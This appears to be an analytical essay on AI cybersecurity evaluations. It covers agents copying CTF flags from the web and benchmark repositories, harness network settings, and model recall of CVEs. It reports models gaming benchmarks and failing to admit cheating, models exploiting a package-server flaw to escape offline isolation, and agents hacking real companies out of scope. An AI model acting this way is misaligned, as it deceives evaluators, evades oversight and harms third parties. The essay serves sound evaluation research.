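Two practice machines from the same study illustrate the difference. On Falafel, the agent repeatedly failed to crack a password hash (a scrambled form of the password). It then retrieved a document explaining that some PHP programs treat hashes of a certain form as the number zero, and used this to log in without the password. PlayerTwo used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent found nothing useful in its search and gave up after three failed attempts to probe the protocol.

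The results from CRAKEN, Co-RedTeam and APT-Agent come from models that are now well behind the best. On CyberGym, for example, Co-RedTeam's score with its documents was less than half of GLM-5.3's. A newer model has probably learned more of what the weakness descriptions and manuals contain. It is less likely to have learned about an obscure product, or a tool that changed after its training cutoff, so documents on those subjects should keep more of their value.

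## When a connected agent finds the answer online

The CSAW write-ups that Shao and colleagues kept out of CRAKEN's document collection are still on the web, where a connected agent can find them. Solution lookup, which means solving a test by finding its published answer or walkthrough, can raise an agent's score without making it any better at the skill the test is supposed to measure.

### Why public benchmarks have public answers

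Solving a capture-the-flag challenge means recovering a secret string, the flag. After a competition ends, players and organisers often publish walkthroughs, and some include the flag. Benchmarks such as Cybench and NYU CTF Bench reuse challenges from past competitions. If the flag has not changed, an agent that finds it online can submit it without attempting the challenge.

Benchmarks built from historical bugs have a similar weakness, because developers have already published the fixes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found examples on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair old bugs in open-source software. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. In two cases, OpenAI's o3 used that access to read the fix in a newer version of the code.

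On a benchmark of CVE flaws, a connected agent might find the patch, a detailed write-up or a public exploit. It would usually still have to attack the test copy of the software, because the grader checks for an effect such as a deleted database entry. On a challenge with a fixed flag, an agent that finds the flag online only has to submit it.

An agent that looks up solutions during a test, rather than recalling them from training, can use walkthroughs published after its model's knowledge cutoff. Using a recent challenge therefore prevents lookup only until someone posts the answer. Agents can also find answers without the internet. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that testers had accidentally left accessible.

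### Adding web search to D-CIPHER

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) measured how much web access could raise a score. They added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, the system CRAKEN is built on, and called the result D-CIPHER-WEB. They tested both versions on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Each version had up to three attempts at each challenge, with about $3 in model fees per attempt.

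D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of the challenges and D-CIPHER-WEB solved 24.07%. These percentages match 68 and 130 successes in 540 attempts, so they apparently average the results of the study's three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each attempting all 180 challenges.

The researchers then searched the logs and found 71 lookup attempts. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In the other eight, it followed a walkthrough it had retrieved. The sources included personal blogs, GitHub and CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions.

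On a challenge called 1nsayne, the agent got the flag without a walkthrough. It found the benchmark's documentation, installed the benchmark's Python package and printed the challenge's entry, which contained the flag. The challenge was meant to test whether the agent could work out what a compiled program did, but none of these steps involved the program.

Copied flags could account for almost the entire improvement. D-CIPHER-WEB had 130 successes, 62 more than D-CIPHER, and the logs contain 63 copied flags. Subtracting those 63 leaves 67 successes, or 12.4%, nearly the same as the score without web search.

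This calculation is approximate because some of the 63 cases may have been repeated attempts at the same challenge, and D-CIPHER-WEB might have solved some challenges without copying the flag. Searching also used part of the $3 budget, which could have hidden a small benefit from legitimate research. Still, the results show little sign that finding general techniques online made the agent much better at solving challenges.

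The prompt probably made agents look up answers more often. D-CIPHER-WEB had to begin with a web search, and its prompt for challenges on exploiting compiled programs included an example plan that starts by researching "techniques and solutions". In the 71 attempts, the researchers had told agents to search, and agents that merely have the option might search much less often.

The models are also much weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model would solve more of the challenges by itself, so it would gain less from copying, but it might also be better at finding the answers.

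### Live competitions and the instruction to ignore prior knowledge

Lee and colleagues made two further comparisons to find out how much NYU CTF Bench overstates what agents can do. In the first, they entered agents in five live competitions in July and August 2025, before the solutions were public. They used EnIGMA and D-CIPHER without the added search tool, each with the same three models.

The six combinations of agent and model solved an average of 14.4% of the old NYU CTF Bench challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Every combination had at least twice the solve rate on the old challenges, so the gap is not due to one unusual model or agent.

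However, this comparison does not measure solution lookup, because neither agent had the search tool. Part of the gap may come from the models having seen walkthroughs of the NYU CTF Bench challenges in training. Those challenges all predate the models' knowledge cutoffs, which range from April 2024 to early 2025, while the live competitions took place after them.

The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime gives each competition a weight based on participation, results and votes, and players use this weight as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the live competitions and 31.6 for those in NYU CTF Bench. But two competitions with weights of 55 and 69 raised the live average, and the other three had weights of about 25. A competition's weight is also a poor guide to the difficulty of any single challenge in it.

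In the second comparison, Lee and colleagues kept the same NYU CTF Bench challenges but changed D-CIPHER's prompt, adding "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and telling the agent to rely on its own reasoning. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%).

This removes the difference in difficulty but does not isolate the effect of lookup either. The researchers wanted to discourage both remembering a solution and searching for one, so the drop could reflect less of either. Solving these challenges also requires knowledge from training, such as how a cipher works, and an agent that took the instruction literally might avoid using that knowledge. A model also cannot reliably separate what it remembers about a challenge from what it works out.

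Chance could explain the difference too. If the two sets of 360 results were independent samples from agents with equal ability, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time.

The comparison between D-CIPHER and D-CIPHER-WEB is the study's most direct evidence about agents looking up answers, mainly because the logs record where the flags came from. The other two comparisons suggest that agents also do better on old challenges for other reasons, but do not show which reasons matter most.

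### What reviewers found in Cybench transcripts

Agents also look up answers without being told to start with a web search. Hamin and Edelman described CAISI's review of its past evaluations in November 2025. CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases it reported.

On Cybench, the review found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using an answer or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs from the command line, searched the text for that competition's flag prefix, and submitted the matching string. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can therefore look up a solution without a dedicated search tool.

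The four cases made up 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, which implies a total of about 1,100 to 1,600 logs. Hamin and Edelman treat the percentage as a lower bound because the tool may have missed some cases. CAISI also collected the logs for other purposes and ran some models more often than others, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking models by how readily they cheat.

An audit by the research group DebugML found a higher rate, 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Unlike CAISI's, its denominator leaves out failed runs.

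In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it analysed tried to cheat on some of its cyber tasks, counting failed attempts. Searching the internet for solutions was a common method, as were attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat. This is compatible with CAISI's finding that only two of the more capable models succeeded with online answers, because CAISI counted successes rather than attempts. A weak model may try a shortcut as often as a strong one but fail more often. All the models CAISI checked also tried another shortcut, guessing Cybench flags from clues in the challenge, and none ever guessed correctly.

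Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they seemed to think the actions were allowed. Their written reasoning often did not mention the issue. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

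### Kimi K3 and the benchmark's own repository

In August 2026, the US security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had looked up information online during a cybersecurity benchmark. Frontier Security was running the test with free evaluation software from AISI. It had blocked most of the internet but left a few sites, including GitHub, reachable so that the test machine could install and update software.

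Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, quotes Frontier Security's account. Kimi K3 examined its network connection, found that it could reach GitHub, and downloaded the benchmark's official repository. It then read the solution from those files. Frontier Security says the model "didn't solve the task natively at all".

Kimi K3 used a connection that the testers had left open, according to the company. Some coverage made this sound like a more sophisticated attack. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes the model as having escaped to the open internet, though it adds that the model did not hack anything.

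AISI disputed that its software was at fault. A representative quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) said that the institute had not been involved, that Frontier Security had provided no evidence for its claims, and that the problems came from how the company had configured the tool. The last point fits Frontier Security's description of its own settings. The public evidence for the incident is still mostly the company's own account, and one reported case is not enough to estimate how often Kimi K3 does this.

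The incident only weakly supports the argument by Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, that Kimi K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model". It shows that the model could explore its surroundings and recognise where an answer was likely to be, which are useful skills for an attacker. But finding a solution in a public repository does not require exploiting anything, and GPT-5 and o3 had also used online answers. Kimi K3 never solved the task itself, so the run does not show whether it could have.

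Evidence about Kimi K3's actual abilities has to come from other tests. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran one in July that had no connection with Frontier Security's test, and they describe it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Why the rates differ so much

The published counts produce very different percentages:

| Test | Lookups | Compared with | Rate |
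|---|---|---|---|
| D-CIPHER-WEB, all lookup attempts | 71 | 540 pairs of model and challenge | Up to 13% |
| D-CIPHER-WEB, copied flags | 63 | 130 successes | Up to 48% |
| Cybench, DebugML audit | 16 | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| Cybench, US government review | 4 | All logs, roughly 1,300 | 0.3% |

These can all be correct because they measure different things. Part of the difference between the two Cybench figures comes from the denominator. If agents succeed in 20% of their runs and 3.4% of those successes come from lookup, then successes from lookup make up about 0.7% of all runs. At a 9% success rate, they would make up about 0.3%, the same as in CAISI's logs.

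Combining results across models can also hide one model's high rate. Most of the models CAISI reviewed had no successful lookups on Cybench, so their runs lowered the overall percentage. If CAISI had run GPT-5 once on each of the 40 challenges, its three successful lookups would be 7.5% of its runs. With ten runs per challenge, they would be 0.75%.

An agent's instructions also affect whether it looks for the answer online. D-CIPHER-WEB had to search before doing anything else, while an agent in an ordinary Cybench run might never search. Whether a search finds anything useful depends on how thoroughly other people have documented the challenge. NYU CTF Bench was especially exposed because anyone could install a package containing all the flags. Lee and colleagues found clear evidence of lookup on 22.7% of its 2018 challenges and 21.8% of those from 2017, which had years of published walkthroughs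 for the agents to find.

Finally, reviewers have to decide what counts as finding the answer online. Reading a general article about a type of cipher is different from reading a walkthrough of the challenge, but an agent may find both in one search. An automated reviewer can also miss a lookup in a long transcript, particularly if the agent downloads a page and does not mention using it.

Even an exact lookup rate would not be enough to calculate how much a score is inflated, because the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway. Suppose an agent can solve 50 of 100 challenges by itself. It looks up the answers to 20 chosen at random, ten of which it could have solved, and solves 40 of the remaining 80. Its score is 60%, ten points above its real ability. Lookups account for a third of its successes, but counting them all as failures would give a score of 40%, ten points too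 low.

In practice, agents may be more likely to look for an answer after they get stuck. If so, most lookups would replace failures, and removing those lookups would give a more accurate score. An agent that searches immediately, as D-CIPHER-WEB had to, will also copy answers to some challenges it could have solved.

### Whether searching is cheating

One objection is that attackers use the internet, so an agent that searches is behaving realistically. Lee and colleagues accept much of this, even though their study is a warning about lookup. They point out that capture-the-flag competitors usually start by searching for relevant techniques and similar cases, and that other players don't consider this cheating. They also object to simply turning off web search, because this could hide some of what an agent can do.

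Comparing agents with human players justifies letting an agent search for techniques, but not letting it copy flags. During a live competition, a player can read about a type of attack but should not be able to find a walkthrough of the challenge, because nobody has published one. An agent that attempts the same challenge five years later has an advantage the original players lacked.

Researchers also use the word "cheating" in different ways. Lee and colleagues define it as relying on earlier write-ups instead of solving the challenge. AISI's definition covers actions outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Hamin and Edelman focus on whether the action undermines what the evaluation is meant to measure. D-CIPHER-WEB arguably followed its instructions when it searched for a solution, but its copied flags made the score a poor measure of hacking skill. An agent that copies a flag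 after the testers have forbidden it has the same effect on the score and also shows that it will break a rule.

For interpreting a score, the important question is what the agent found and how much work remained:

| What the agent finds | What it still has to do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| A general technique | Recognise that it applies and build an attack | It can apply published knowledge to a new target |
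| A public exploit for a real product | Match it to the target, then run or adapt it | It can attack vulnerable copies of that product |
| A walkthrough of the puzzle | Follow the steps | It can carry out a known solution |
| The puzzle's flag | Submit it | It can find a published answer |

Lee and colleagues describe a search of the first kind. In a challenge called target_practice, the program takes a memory address from the player and runs the code there. The program also contains a function that prints the flag. D-CIPHER-WEB searched for common challenge types and exploitation techniques, read an introductory website, and examined the program. It then sent the function's address, which made the program print the flag. The website did not contain the answer, so the agent still had to analyse the program and work out the attack.

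D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without searching. It examined the program, found the function and supplied its address in much the same way. The researchers' conclusion that the search contributed materially to this success is therefore doubtful, though the example does show that a search can be legitimate.

An agent that finds a public exploit for a real product has less to work out, but it can do as much damage with that exploit as with one it wrote itself. Rohlf's objection to the 2024 experiment was about GPT-4's skill, not the harm it could do. Mai and colleagues found that public attack code often fails to run, so using someone else's exploit can also take some skill.

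A test that measures the danger to unpatched systems can reasonably count a downloaded exploit as a success, but a test that measures exploit development should not. ExploitGym measures exploit development, so its AI judge rejects copies of known public exploits.

The same reasoning applies to CVE entries and patches. Anyone attacking a disclosed flaw can look them up, so doing so is realistic in a one-day setting. In a zero-day setting, looking them up defeats the purpose of withholding the description. Someone searching for an unknown flaw could not find a CVE entry for it, just as a developer fixing a new bug could not copy the fix from a future version of the software.

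Following a walkthrough of an artificial puzzle partly tests an agent's skill, because the agent may still need to correct commands, write code or adapt the steps to a different machine. Agents in BountyBench's Exploit task are in a similar position, since they receive a full report of the flaw. But only eight of D-CIPHER-WEB's 71 lookup attempts involved following a walkthrough, and copying the flag requires none of this work.

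An agent can sometimes copy a challenge's flag from a public repository, but a real attacker usually can't find the contents of a company's database that way. The closest real equivalent is probably a password that an employee accidentally published on GitHub. An attacker who uses that password has broken into a real system, so a test of whether agents can find leaked passwords should count this as a success. A capture-the-flag challenge about breaking a cipher should not count a copied flag, because an agent could then pass without being able to break the cipher.

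## What an offline harness removes and what it leaves

Disconnecting an agent from the internet is the surest way to stop it from copying an answer off the web. But this also removes manuals, software downloads and other resources an attacker would normally use, so some testers leave part of the connection in place. The table lists the settings from most to least restrictive, although the order of the middle ones depends on how the tester configures them.

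| Network setting | What the agent can still get | Main error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | Supplied files, installed tools, training memory | A missing tool looks like a lack of skill |
| Package downloads only | New tools, and often newer versions of the target | A newer version reveals the patch |
| Approved sites | Whatever those sites host | An approved site may host the answer |
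| Dated copy of the web | Saved pages from before a chosen date | Gaps in the copy hide useful pages |
| Filtered search | Most of the web | Some answers get through, and some harmless pages don't |
| Open internet | Everything public | Copied answers count as skill |

### Between offline and connected

A disconnected agent still has everything on its own machine. Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers, comes with Metasploit, so an agent running on it may have a ready-made exploit for an old flaw. The target's files can also reveal the flaw. If a tester copies a project's full code history onto the machine, that history may include the later change that fixed the flaw.

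A disconnected agent may also fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill. In the packaging test by Mai and colleagues, none of the 30 public exploits ran without the code libraries they needed. An agent's own attack can fail the same way if it needs a library the agent cannot download. Testers can install common tools beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need.

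Allowing package downloads solves most of this problem. ExploitGym permits them and blocks the rest of the internet. But a package repository often carries newer versions of the software under attack. In a test meant to be zero-day, an agent that could download WordPress plugins could get the patch by fetching Tutor LMS 2.7.1, without reading anything about the flaw. Testers can prevent this by freezing the repository at a date before the fix or by removing the target from it.

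A model in an offline harness can still reach the internet through the server that supplies the packages. In updates on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had no direct internet access during an ExploitGym test but reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages.

A list of approved sites gives the tester more control over which sites the agent visits, but not over what it reads there. WordPress's documentation would teach an agent how capability checks work without revealing which functions in Tutor LMS lack one. GitHub also hosts documentation, but alongside patches, public exploits and benchmark solutions, and Kimi K3 found its answer there. Scores from two teams with different lists are therefore hard to compare, even if both teams describe their access as "restricted".

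With a dated copy of the web, the tester chooses a moment in the disclosure sequence. For the Tutor LMS flaw, a few days make a large difference:

| Date of the copy | What it could contain about CVE-2024-4223 |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Nothing |
| 15 May 2024 | The changelog's warning and the fixed code |
| 17 May 2024 | The CVE entry and its link to the patch as well |

Such a copy keeps general reference material and leaves out walkthroughs written later. It will usually have gaps, though, and an agent cannot use the live services that some pages depend on, so the score may be too low. The score may be too high if a page has an old publication date but the copy saved a later, edited version. The date limits only what the agent reads during the test, not what the model learned in training.

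Filtered search gives access to the current web but is meant to hide pages that give away the answer. This is hard for old, well-documented challenges because one missed page may be enough. Suppose 20 pages contain the solution to a challenge and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one. It will miss at least one page about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A filter strict enough to block every page that mentions Tutor LMS would hide the plugin's manual as well as the advisory. The filter must also cover direct downloads, since GPT-5 fetched its Cybench walkthroughs from the command line.

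When a model can use the open internet, its score also depends on the date of the test. If someone publishes an exploit between two tests of the same model, the second score may be higher.

Agents can also affect each other's results. In a July 2026 test by AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). The news site CyberScoop reports that agents sometimes left public notes for each other on GitHub. This makes measures such as pass@5 harder to interpret, because a later attempt may succeed by using something an earlier one left behind.

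### Flaws the model already knows

None of these settings removes what a model learned in training. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stealing all the personal data in a detailed simulation of the network from the Equifax data breach. The model had only a command line on a Kali Linux machine, and it succeeded by "instantly recognizing a publicized CVE and writing code to exploit it". According to Anthropic, it did not need to look anything up or revise its code.

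Blocking the internet would have made no difference to that attack. Sonnet 4.5 effectively had one-day information, because it could recall what an advisory would have told it. Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether the model also remembered an existing exploit or wrote a new one from its knowledge of the flaw.

The Equifax breach is probably close to the best case for recall. It happened in 2017 and became one of the best-known breaches in history, so the web contains many descriptions of the flaw behind it. A model is much less likely to recall the details of a flaw in a small WordPress plugin. Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded on only a minority of Anthropic's test networks when it worked without the custom tools that earlier models had needed, so recalling a famous CVE was evidently not enough for most of them.

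Even a vague memory of a vulnerability can help a model exploit it. A model that remembers only that an old version of Tutor LMS lacked some capability checks knows roughly what the CVE entry says, so it does not have to test for every common type of web attack. The transcript may not show why the model started in the right place.

Testers cannot reliably stop a model from using prior knowledge of a flaw during a test. Instructing it to ignore that knowledge, as Lee and colleagues did, is too crude. Asking the model about the flaw beforehand is not a safe check either, because a model that fails to describe CVE-2024-4223 from the number alone might still recognise the vulnerable code.

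The remaining options are to use flaws disclosed after the training cutoff or to plant new ones in the software. Using recently disclosed flaws means finding a new set for each generation of models. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes developers make.

### What cutoff comparisons can detect

Researchers often check whether a model remembers flaws from its training data by comparing its results on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. Memory should help most when the agent has no description of the flaw, because a description supplies much of what the model might otherwise recall. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 without descriptions reproduced about 48 of the 1,365 older flaws and five of the 142 newer ones, or about 3.5% of each group.

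With only five successes, this is weak evidence against an effect of memory. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on the newer flaws runs from about 1.5% to 8%. At the lower end, GPT-4.1's success rate on the older flaws would be more than twice its rate on the newer ones, and at the upper end less than half.

With descriptions, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the data do not rule out a large effect. If the true gap were seven points, most of GPT-4.1's success on the older flaws would depend on whatever made them easier, whether memory or something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on the older flaws than on the newer ones.

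Recall of individual flaws is much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4.1 had memorised ten of the older flaws well enough to reproduce them without a description, and would otherwise have failed on all ten. This would raise its score on the older flaws by only 0.7 points, too little to notice in a comparison with five successes on newer flaws. Yet the ten would make up about a fifth of its 48 successes on older flaws. A cutoff comparison can therefore show that memory does not explain most of a score, but not that every success came from analysing the code.

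BountyBench has even less data for this purpose, with only 40 flaws, and the best agent without any information exploited five. Suppose 20 of the flaws came before a model's cutoff and 20 after it. If memory made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall on the same side of the cutoff about a third of the time by chance, and all five would about 5% of the time.

Agents in BountyBench succeeded far more often with the full report, so comparing scores from before and after the cutoff would be more precise in that setting. But the report already contains most of what a model could usefully remember, so similar scores would show little about what the agent could do from memory without it.

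Even with a much larger benchmark, it would be hard to separate the effects of memory from other differences between old and new flaws. If the older flaws are harder, memory might raise the score on them just enough to match the score on the newer ones. The cutoff is also imprecise. Fixes often appear in public code before the flaw is disclosed, as they did for Firefox, so a model may have seen the patch for a flaw that counts as new. It may also have learned about similar mistakes in the same project.

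Transcripts can provide better evidence of whether an agent used training data about a particular flaw. If the agent names a CVE number or a function that appears nowhere in the material it has read during the run, that detail probably came from its training data. But a transcript without such details proves little, because a model can use information from training without mentioning it.

### Network access in the tests of 2026

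AI companies and government institutes do not all use the same network settings, and the actual connection has sometimes differed from the intended one.

| Test | Intended access | Actual access |
|---|---|---|
| Four Anthropic tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exercises by Irregular for Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Open internet, by mistake |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test, July 2026 | No direct access | Internet, through a flaw the models exploited |
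| AISI's simulated networks, July 2026 | Open internet | Open internet |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), most of the company's cyber test environments have no internet connection, and the model's instructions state this. However, Anthropic's descriptions of four cyber capability tests in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) do not state whether the agent could reach the internet.

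The omission matters more for the Firefox test than for some others, because the model starts from known crashes in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in version 148. An agent with internet access could have looked up the fixes. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), and a reader needs to know whether it had internet access to interpret that result.

In the OSS-Fuzz test, by contrast, the model gets a fully patched program and no clues about any particular flaw. Mythos 5.1 found at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of attempts. Internet access would probably have helped less here, since an unreported flaw has no advisory or patch to look up.

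For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the harness that Lee and Brumley supply with the benchmark. The harness has no search tool, but the agent may still have had internet access because it can run shell commands.

OpenAI says that it intended its ExploitGym agents to have no direct internet access and that the exercises Irregular ran with OpenAI's models were also meant to be offline. This does not establish whether OpenAI's other cyber results came from offline tests.

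AISI instead enabled internet access in its July exercise, to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that allowing internet access was standard in its cyber testing.

A single system card can therefore mix results from offline and connected tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five capability tests of its own alongside tests on AISI's simulated networks. If both organisations followed their usual practice, most of Anthropic's tests were offline and the tests on AISI's networks were connected. Part of any difference between the two sets of results could come from what the agent could look up or download.

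AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. Later tests may therefore not have had the open access it allowed in July. One such test is reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), where the two models compromised a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in on every completed run.

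None of these accounts describes the network settings in Google's own cyber tests, so they give no basis for comparing Google with the others.

The Irregular exercises show that even a clear statement of the setting can be wrong. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access. It did have access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this until Anthropic reviewed its records. These runs differ from a normal connected test, because an agent that believes it is offline may never try to search. Anthropic counted the cases in which its models broke into outside systems, but that count doesn't show how often an agent used the accidental connection to look something up, so it is unclear whether the mistake raised any scores.

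### When the targets were real

Internet access also creates a risk for people unconnected to the test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of data belonging to a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name.

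In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that it had missed a set of transcripts in that review, containing a fourth incident from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. It revised this explanation after a closer analysis, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks.

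OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in another exercise run by Irregular. The model was instructed to attack a fictional target and acted as if it were offline, but the target's name matched a real web domain. The model broke into the real website and operated it with credentials it found. As of 4 August, Irregular had found no impact beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company normally checks whether an invented name belongs to an existing company or website.

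Agents caused similar problems when testers had deliberately connected them to the internet. In its July exercise, AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and by October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls.

Missing instructions may have contributed to both sets of incidents. AISI listed the networks its agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the company thinks clearer prompts might have prevented the incidents.

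But clearer instructions may not be enough. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems, but they are high enough that a tester should not rely on the model alone to stay within the test.

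## Which attackers each setting describes

The same model can score very differently in connected and offline tests, and each score may be right for a different attacker. Someone hunting for an unknown flaw has no CVE entry to read. Someone who attacks on the day of disclosure has the advisory and usually the patch, and someone who waits a month may be able to download a working exploit. Occasionally the agent has no outside connection, for example when it runs on a hacked machine inside a closed network.

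### Matching tests to attackers

| Attacker | What the agent can use | Closest test | Misleading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks an unknown flaw | The target and general information online | Zero-day prompt, connected, on a flaw nobody has published | The same test on an old flaw, where the agent can find the CVE entry |
| Attacks on disclosure day | The advisory and usually the patch as well | One-day prompt with the patch and a copy of the web from that day | Connected test on an old flaw, with years of later write-ups |
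| Attacks after a public exploit appears | The exploit as well | One-day prompt with the open internet | Offline test without the exploit |
| Has no outside connection | Supplied files, installed tools and training memory | Offline harness with a model the attacker can run locally | Any connected test |

An attacker looking for an unknown flaw can read the product's documentation and learn about similar mistakes online. An offline zero-day test gives the agent neither resource, so it is somewhat harder than the real attacker's task. Connecting the agent to the internet solves this only if nobody has published anything about the flaw.

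To represent an attacker on the day a vulnerability is disclosed, an offline agent with the advisory and the patch is a reasonable substitute for one with a copy of the web from that day, though it lacks reference pages and software downloads. Once a public exploit exists, the open internet is the realistic setting, because an offline test leaves out that exploit, the most useful thing the attacker has.

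A large hosted model's score in an offline harness is weak evidence about an attacker with no outside connection. Many of the strongest models run on their developers' servers, so an agent that uses one needs a connection to that server. An agent with no connection at all has to run its model on local hardware, with whatever tools and exploits its operator loaded beforehand. The hosted model's offline score is more useful as a measure of what the model can do with the information it has.

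### How the score depends on the date

A simple model shows the effect of time. Suppose an agent attacks many targets, each with a disclosed flaw that its owner has not patched. Its overall success rate is

success = s·a + (1 − s)·b

where s is the share of targets whose flaw has a public exploit, a is the agent's success rate when it adapts one, and b is its success rate when it works from the advisory. The numbers below are invented:

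| | Disclosure day | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| s, share with a public exploit | 5% | 60% |
| a, success when adapting an exploit | 80% | 80% |
| b, success from the advisory | 30% | 30% |
| Overall success | 32.5% | 60% |

After four weeks, the agent's success rate has almost doubled, though its skill has not changed. A connected test on flaws at least four weeks old would give about 60%, which greatly overstates what the agent could have done on disclosure day. An offline test with the advisory in the prompt measures b, or 30%, which is nearly right for disclosure day but only about half the true figure four weeks later.

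The formula is equivalent to b + s(a − b). If a and b stay the same, the error from testing at the wrong time is the change in s multiplied by the gap between a and b, which here is 0.55 × 50, or 27.5 percentage points. If a better model raised b to 75% while a stayed at 80%, the same change in s would move the result by less than three points. The choice between an offline and a connected one-day test therefore matters much less for a model that can already build most attacks from an advisory.

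The share s is a percentage of targets, not of CVE entries. If only ten of 100 flaws have public exploits, but those ten are in popular products that make up 60% of the targets, then s is 60%. It is hard to estimate s from the catalogue because s depends on how many people run each product.

In practice a and b also change. Easy flaws probably attract public exploits first, which would leave harder ones behind and lower b, though detailed write-ups would raise b. Mai and colleagues found that much public attack code fails to run, so a is lower than the phrase "public exploit" might suggest.

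We can't calculate a and b separately from a single connected score. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15. If GPT-4 succeeded on all 11 of those and two of the other four, a would be 100% and b 50%. If it succeeded on nine of the 11 and all four of the others, a would be 82% and b 100%, and the public exploits would have given it no advantage.

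### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) suggests that attackers exploit very few publicly disclosed flaws. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Over those eight months, Google counted 141 flaws that were both newly disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Total disclosures for the period would be about 40,000 at January's rate and 86,000 at August's, so the exploited share was probably between 0.16% and 0.35%.

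This share can't substitute for s, because researchers publish exploits for flaws that attackers ignore, and attackers sometimes have private exploits for flaws with no public code. Counting the code on GitHub wouldn't give a reliable value either. Adrian Sanabria, who follows security incidents, cites research by Root Evidence suggesting that such code is a poor sign of whether criminals have a working exploit. The value of s is therefore uncertain, and the 5% and 60% in the example are not estimates of it.

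For many exploited flaws, the attacks come before the advisory. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports an average of eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025, or about 96 for the year. If Google counted these on the same basis as its 127 exploited flaws, about three-quarters of the flaws were zero-days when attackers first used them. The monthly figure reached 22 in August 2026, which may have been an unusual month. Google still attributes this year's growth in exploitation to attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws, not to "a flood of new zero-days".

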